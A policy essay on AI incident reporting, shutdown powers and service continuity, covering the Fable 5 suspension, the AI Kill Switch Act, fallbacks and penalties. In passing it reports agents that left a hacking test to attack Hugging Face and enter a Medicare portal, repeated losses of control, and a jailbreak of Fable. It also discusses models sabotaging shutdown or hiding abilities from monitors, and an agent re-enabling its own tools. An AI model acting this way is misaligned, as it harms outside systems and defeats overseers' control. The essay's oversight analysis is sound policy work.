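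Using several models from one developer gives limited protection against outages, because one fault can affect more than one of them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records a fault on 24 August, from 04:50 to 07:36 UTC, during which Anthropic was investigating errors on Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8. A customer whose only fallback was an older Claude model could have lost both its main model and its backup. Many requests may still have worked, but if all had failed, those 2 hours and 46 minutes would have used almost a third of the downtime that a 99.9 percent availability target allows in a year.

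Even suppliers in separate regions can fail together if they run the same model or have to obey the same government order.

### What customers lost when Fable 5 stopped

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order to block both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

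Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after an outage of about 19 days. That is about 52 times the downtime that 99.9 percent availability allows in a year.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the shutdown did little to improve safety, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

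Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, so for many of them the loss meant lower quality, not a complete outage. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, so even an order that spared Americans would have affected the company.

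Legion's claim warrants some caution because it is one side's argument in a lawsuit, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable. Few hospitals could have redesigned their work around it that quickly. The same order might have done far more damage a year later.

The order's legal basis didn't fit the problem well. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the Commerce Department relied on export-control law, including a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, yet restricted nearly all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models but calls for a transparent process set out in statute.

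The affair also showed that a customer's contract and backup servers can't protect it from a foreign government's order. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* warns British organisations that dependence on a foreign technology company creates a single point of failure outside their control. The firm also concedes that no British-made model could match Fable 5. A less capable model that a hospital runs on its own machines might still be good enough to sort referrals.

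In September 2026 OpenAI took a more limited step and paused tool use in its most capable models. Tools let a model search files, run code or operate other software. Without them, it can still answer questions but can't do much as an agent. It is unclear how much paying customers lost, since OpenAI also uses tools in its own training and tests. A similar pause at Alder would hardly affect a hospital whose staff paste referrals into the model, but it would stop the service at a hospital where an agent collects referrals from a database.

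### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make developers prepare for a shutdown. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to a company that offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have 90 days to update these definitions and would then revise them every year.

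CISA would have the same 90 days to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Such an incident would be any of these:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
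- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown controls
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

After a covered incident, the department could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, tell operators and users as far as practicable how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify.

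The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

When CISA writes the shutdown rules, the bill requires it to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it only has to consider these things, and the bill doesn't clearly require any developer to have a fallback ready.

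The duty to consider infrastructure also applies to the rules but not to emergency orders. A shutdown order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't require the department to weigh the harm of stopping the model. One added sentence could require that, and another could let a hospital or power company ask for an exception. At present, only the company that receives the order can petition the department.

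The emergency power has a more serious weakness. The department could use it only after finding that an incident "has occurred", so evidence that a model is about to help with an attack might not be enough. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power is better here because it covers imminent risks.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a hacking evaluation. The government could reply that the red-teaming exclusion requires a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good chance of winning that argument. The exclusion should end when a model reaches anything outside the test.

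The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in a few weeks.

### Stopping a model without abandoning its users

Most safety problems don't require a developer to switch everything off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes restrictions that developers can combine: blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, prohibiting some uses or shutting the model down.

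The table applies similar measures to the hospitals that use Alder's model.

| Measure | When it might be enough | Effect on the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain accounts | A few customers misuse the model | None, if their accounts aren't involved |
| Limit requests per hour | Misuse depends on large numbers of requests | Slower sorting unless Alder exempts them |
| Withdraw some or all tools | An agent exceeds its permissions | Staff enter referrals by hand |
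| Switch to an older model | The new model has a flaw that the old one lacks | Different answers, within limits they have already tested |
| Stop all the developer's models | The flaw affects every version, or an intruder controls the service | Staff sort by hand or use another supplier |

O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a company that limits most customers' use of a model but exempts emergency services and energy companies it approved in advance. This works when the danger comes from other people misusing the model. It would be a bad idea if the model were giving dangerous advice, because a mistake could do the most harm at the exempt organizations.

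Tools are a good place to start because a developer can withdraw them in stages. If Alder's agents start entering strangers' servers, Alder could cut off internet access first and then code execution, leaving the model still able to sort text. To do that quickly, Alder must build a separate switch for each tool in advance. It should also keep the switches out of its agents' reach, or an agent might turn its own tools back on.

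Anthropic already uses an older model as a partial fallback. When Fable 5's safety filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the new filter it added before the relaunch blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the restored service behaved somewhat differently than before. A hospital should rerun its tests after any change like that, even though the model has the same name.

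Keeping an older model ready means paying for chips and for staff to maintain it. The model also needs a separate way to run, because one fault can affect several models from the same developer, as happened in the August outage.

The customer's manual procedure is the only fallback that doesn't depend on an AI supplier. Staff need printed instructions, access to the original referrals and enough practice to keep up. They should occasionally work without the model for a few hours. This will be unpopular, but it will show whether the backlog calculation is right.

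Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits what a model can do without human approval and makes its changes easy to reverse. This also makes a shutdown safer. For example, if the model only suggests urgency ratings, staff can continue from the last rating they approved, but if it has been rebooking appointments by itself, they first have to work out what it changed.

Gartner, a research and advisory company, told customers after the Fable suspension to rank their AI uses by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on a particular model. It also advised them to pause work that couldn't tolerate a substitute model with lower quality or different safety behaviour. Pausing is sensible for writing software, but a hospital can't pause its referrals, so it needs to have dealt with the substitute's differences before a suspension happens.

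Planned retirement of a model is easier because nobody has to act within minutes. Alder should give hospitals several months' notice and run the old and new models together for part of that time. The hospitals could then send the same referrals to both and compare the results before switching.

### Who should bear the duty

British financial firms remain responsible for managing their own risks even when a designated supplier provides the service. Hospitals should too, because Alder doesn't know which patients can wait and can't send people to sort referrals by hand.

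But the hospitals can't keep a copy of Alder's older model ready, separate its tools or find out why it has stopped. If hundreds of hospitals each had to negotiate these things, the small ones would probably get nothing. It is cheaper for Alder to build one fallback that all the hospitals can test.

Someone should also write down where each party's responsibility ends. Thapa and colleagues describe an imaginary electricity operator whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe action after an attacker tampers with its information. The response is delayed partly because it is unclear what the operator and its supplier are each responsible for. Many hospitals would also deal with Alder through a software company, which should have to pass on warnings immediately.

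A draft rule could divide the work like this:

> A **covered developer** must be able to stop a covered model, any of its tools or any customer's access within 15 minutes of deciding to. If an essential operator has told the developer that it relies on a model, the developer must (1) keep a fallback model ready and let the operator test it at least once a year; (2) within 30 minutes of a stop, tell the operator what has stopped and whether the fallback is safe to use; and (3) give at least six months' notice before retiring the model, unless safety or a legal order requires a faster withdrawal. An **essential operator** must set a maximum tolerable disruption, keep a procedure that works without the developer's models and rehearse it every year. No continuity duty or contract requires a developer to keep running a model that it reasonably believes could cause serious harm.

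The last sentence gives safety priority when the two duties conflict. Without it, Alder might hesitate to stop a dangerous model because hospitals could sue over the outage. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set this priority in their contracts, but a statute would also protect a developer whose large customers refused such a clause.

A developer could abuse the exception by calling a model unsafe when it was merely expensive to run. It should therefore have to send the authority its reasons and evidence within 24 hours of a safety stop. As with withdrawn incident warnings, the authority shouldn't penalise an honest mistake.

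The 15- and 30-minute limits are guesses that exercises could improve. Six months may be too long if developers replace their models several times a year, because they would have to maintain many old versions at once. A developer could avoid that by offering one stable version to essential operators and keeping it available for two years, much as software companies offer long-term support for some releases.

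## Supervision, penalties and evidence that reporting rules work

Alder could promise hospitals a fallback and never build it, or decide that the theft of a model wasn't worth reporting. An outside authority has to be able to find out and make the company act. California's SB 53 gives the state's emergency office very little power to do either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

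### The power to check

CISA would have stronger powers under CIRCIA. If it suspects a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce. Companies would also have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Poireault.

CIRCIA gives companies a reason to report an incident before receiving a subpoena. The government can't use a company's report as evidence in an enforcement action, but a security executive told Poireault that this protection doesn't cover answers given under subpoena.

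A subpoena is useful only if the authority already suspects something. Services Australia didn't know that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal until OpenAI wrote to it, so no Australian regulator could have known what to ask for. An AI authority therefore needs the power to inspect without prior suspicion. NIS2 allows this for "essential" companies, including random checks, but for less critical companies the authorities must first have some sign of a violation. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from a developer and test its model.

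An inspector could begin with a random sample of agent logs. If one job in 10,000 involves unauthorised access, checking about 30,000 logs gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, by the rule of thumb used earlier for repeat tests. That is manageable if software reads the logs first. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a single break-in among billions of jobs, so the inspector should also plant fake break-ins in the logs and see whether Alder's own monitoring finds them.

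Employees can report problems that inspectors miss. According to the bill digest reproduced by Sidley, SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who saw agents take over a German wiki might not be protected, both because of their job and because the takeover was hardly a catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

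### Staff and budgets

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive reports. Its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) already tests AI models. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

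CAISI also has little experience of forcing anyone to comply. Its 2025 mandate relies on voluntary agreements and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. CSIS reports that by June 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Body | Role | Known resources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, US | Tests models under voluntary agreements | $10 million a year | No permanent leader |
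| AI Security Institute, UK | Tests models and does research | About $80 million a year, on the AP's comparison | No law requires developers to report to it |
| AI Office, EU | Enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Staff also handle research, innovation and other policy |
| Office of Emergency Services, California | Receives SB 53 reports | A reporting portal, run alongside its cybersecurity work | Years behind on other reports it owes |

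By a rough calculation, checking incident reports could take more than half of CAISSI's $10 million budget. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each reported 80 such events a year, and each report took one specialist two weeks to check, the work would take 800 weeks, or about 18 full-time specialists. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $5.4 million a year.

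CISA estimated a similar cost per report for CIRCIA. It expected the rule to cost the government about $1.2 billion through 2033, or roughly $5,700 for each of the 210,000 reports. But CISA made that estimate before it lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

The specialists also need skills that most agencies lack. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An official has to read all the agent's steps to notice a serious mistake along the way.

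Governments compete with AI developers for the few people who can supervise them. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, notes that one of its writers has since joined California's emergency office, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser now works at OpenAI. These are only three people, but a law that creates an AI office should let it pay well above normal government salaries and restrict how soon its staff can join a company they supervised.

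Independence from politicians matters too. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. A statute could protect the centre's budget without those ties by funding it through fees on covered developers, as is done for many financial regulators.

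### Protecting and answering reports

A spy who obtained a collection of incident reports would learn where every major developer is weak. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied the data, but it still had to warn the people affected. An AI authority should keep technical details on a separate system from the reporting website.

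SB 53 gives reports some confidentiality. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use of models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and the public can report confidentially.

Developers also need a useful reply to their reports. Under NIS2, the national response team should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, giving initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on containing the incident. SB 53 only requires the office to review developers' reports, so it could receive a report of a model escaping its test environment in a new way and never warn other developers.

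The office's record on disaster reports is not encouraging. It must write them after major fires and other emergencies so that officials can learn from what happened, but LAist's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports* found that more than 100 were years overdue. AI reports may be easier because there are fewer of them, but the office still has much the same task of turning an emergency into lessons for others.

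Large developers normally send the office a summary of internal risk every three months, even if nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also says these summaries could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

### How large are the penalties?

The table shows the main sanctions and roughly what the largest fine would mean for Alder, which has $20 billion in annual revenue.

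| Regime | Maximum fine | Alder's maximum | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | None set by the statute | None | Subpoena, court order and possible loss of federal contracts |
| NIS2, essential companies | At least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $400 million | Binding orders and temporary bans on senior managers |
| DORA, critical suppliers | 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover, per day for up to six months | $550,000 a day | Public disclosure of the penalty |
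| UK critical third parties | None | None | Public censure; limits or a ban on serving financial firms |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | Court orders |
| RAISE | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Court orders |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $600 million | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

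Alder earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. O'Melveny explains that the attorney general can seek these penalties from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, so Birch, the invented company with $200 million in revenue, would break the law by failing to report one but would face no SB 53 fine.

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits, so the state relies less on catching violations afterwards. An auditor who finds an unreported incident gives the attorney general evidence to act on. According to CSIS, California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

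The British ban could hurt Alder badly, but it would also hurt the banks that use Alder's model, so regulators would probably hesitate to impose it. An AI authority needs intermediate sanctions. For example, it could bar Alder from running hacking evaluations until it fixes its monitoring, which would put pressure on the company without interrupting any hospital's service.

Even large fines may not persuade a company to report. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that US companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack came out, share prices fell by about 0.7 percent if the company had disclosed it and about 3.6 percent if the company had withheld it.

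Suppose Alder is worth $400 billion and expects the same losses. Disclosure would cost it $2.8 billion, and getting caught would cost $14.4 billion. Hiding the incident is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is below

2.8 / 14.4 = 19 percent

Adding a $600 million fine to the cost of getting caught lowers the figure only to 18.7 percent. The calculation is rough, because the withheld attacks were probably worse and would have hurt share prices more anyway. But it suggests that inspectors and whistleblowers would do more than a bigger fine, because they raise the chance of getting caught. Keeping reports to the authority confidential also helps, because a private report costs Alder far less than $2.8 billion, which makes hiding the incident much less attractive.

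### California's first year

The number of reports made under SB 53 is not publicly known. The emergency office's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

*Trust but Verify* is the fullest study of SB 53 so far, and it mainly offers guidance on carrying out the law. It argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early might lock in bad rules, while waiting might leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to help by making companies disclose evidence about risks and letting officials verify it. The report says California still has to get some choices right, including how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

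The first year gives some reason to doubt that the law will produce enough evidence. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face from the two companies, and about the 80 losses of control from a lawsuit.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind that bill "hypothetical" when it was before the governor in 2024, according to Mission Local. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of a control, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This requirement would have given the state a better argument for demanding a report about Hugging Face, though OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased.

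*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but a weaker defence of California's definition of a reportable incident, because a law meant to provide information should collect information about near misses.

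The annual report may not provide much evidence either. It has to be anonymous, but with so few companies covered, readers could often guess which one had an incident, so the office may publish very little. The annual report also covers only incidents the office has reviewed, and the office doesn't have to review reports from the public. An escaped agent reported by a researcher might therefore never appear in the statistics.

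A useful annual report would give the number of incident reports from developers and from the public, the number the office rejected as below the threshold, and the typical time between an incident and its discovery. None of these figures would reveal a trade secret, and together they would help readers interpret a low number of reports.

### Evidence from older reporting rules

The best study of a notification law is Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), which used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because US states adopted breach-disclosure laws at different times, the study could separate the laws' effect from national trends and from lasting differences between states. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version,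 with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

That benefit is modest and may not carry over to AI. Breach laws require companies to tell consumers that someone has their data, so consumers can freeze their credit, and the bad publicity gives companies a reason to improve security. A confidential report to a government office does neither unless the office passes on a warning. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the study for AI, because the same few state laws would cover most of the leading developers and serious harms have so far been rare.

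Britain's 2018 network security rules show how few incident reports a narrow definition can produce. Water suppliers sent the Drinking Water Inspectorate 15 reports between January 2024 and October 2025, according to figures Recorded Future News obtained from the regulator. Ten weren't about cyber incidents, and the other five concerned cyberattacks on systems outside the rules, which suppliers reported voluntarily.

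The British government's 2022 review of the same rules reported more positive results on security. Just over half of the operators of essential services said they had updated or strengthened their policies since 2018. These answers were self-reported, and the review had no comparison group, so some operators might have made the same changes without the rules.

In its annual count of major telecoms incidents across Europe, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, recorded 170 in 2020. System failures caused 61 percent of them and malicious actions only 4 percent, so a rule that covered only attacks would have missed nearly all of them. This is good evidence that AI law should cover faults as well as intrusions. The total is a weaker guide to whether networks were becoming safer, because it also depends on national reporting thresholds and on how diligently companies report.

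DORA should eventually provide better figures, since the European supervisory authorities must report every year on the number, type, impact and cost of major incidents in finance. But a first-year total is hard to interpret because many firms had previously reported under different definitions or not at all.

Aviation offers a different model, a confidential system for reporting near misses. In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight nearly hit a mountain near Washington after misunderstanding an approach instruction. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The US then set up the reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 and which has received more than two million reports.

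Pilots have good reasons to use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Reports to the system have revealed many hazards, but because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often those hazards occur.

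Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but a report about a new model escaping its test environment might narrow the source to three companies. Still, aviation's practice of taking reports from individuals is worth copying. An AI engineer could warn a neutral body about a near miss without waiting for the company's lawyers, and that body could then warn other developers about the flaw, which nobody did for the TWA crew.

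### Does mandatory reporting discourage companies from looking?

Reporting rules can discourage developers from looking for incidents, because a developer that finds none has nothing to report. SB 53 makes this worse by starting its 15-day reporting deadline when a developer discovers an incident, so careful monitoring brings more duties and more embarrassment.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of old agent runs, and SB 53 probably didn't require it to report the result. If California had fined companies for each incident they found, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against looking. Instead of punishing discoveries, a law can require monitoring, penalise companies that hide what they find or fail to monitor, and treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

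A monitoring duty, which OpenAI itself supports, also protects careful companies, because their competitors can't gain an advantage by looking less.

Too much reporting can also hide problems. Companies that objected to CISA's draft rule said it would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA responded by asking for examples of incidents that shouldn't count. The two-tier definition proposed earlier would reduce this problem for AI.

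### Does it favour large companies?

Compliance costs are a greater burden on small companies. If monitoring and reporting cost $2 million a year, Alder would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on them and Birch 1 percent. Large developers may also have less to change. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, so a newcomer may have to build what the leading companies already have.

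SB 53's size thresholds remove much of this objection. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. The incident report is also short, with four required items.

Monitoring is the expensive part, but exempting Birch from it would be a mistake if Birch's agents can break into other companies' systems. The authority could instead provide free monitoring software and give small developers longer to send a full analysis. The deadline for the first warning should be the same for all developers, because a hospital under attack needs that warning just as quickly whether the agent came from Birch or Alder.
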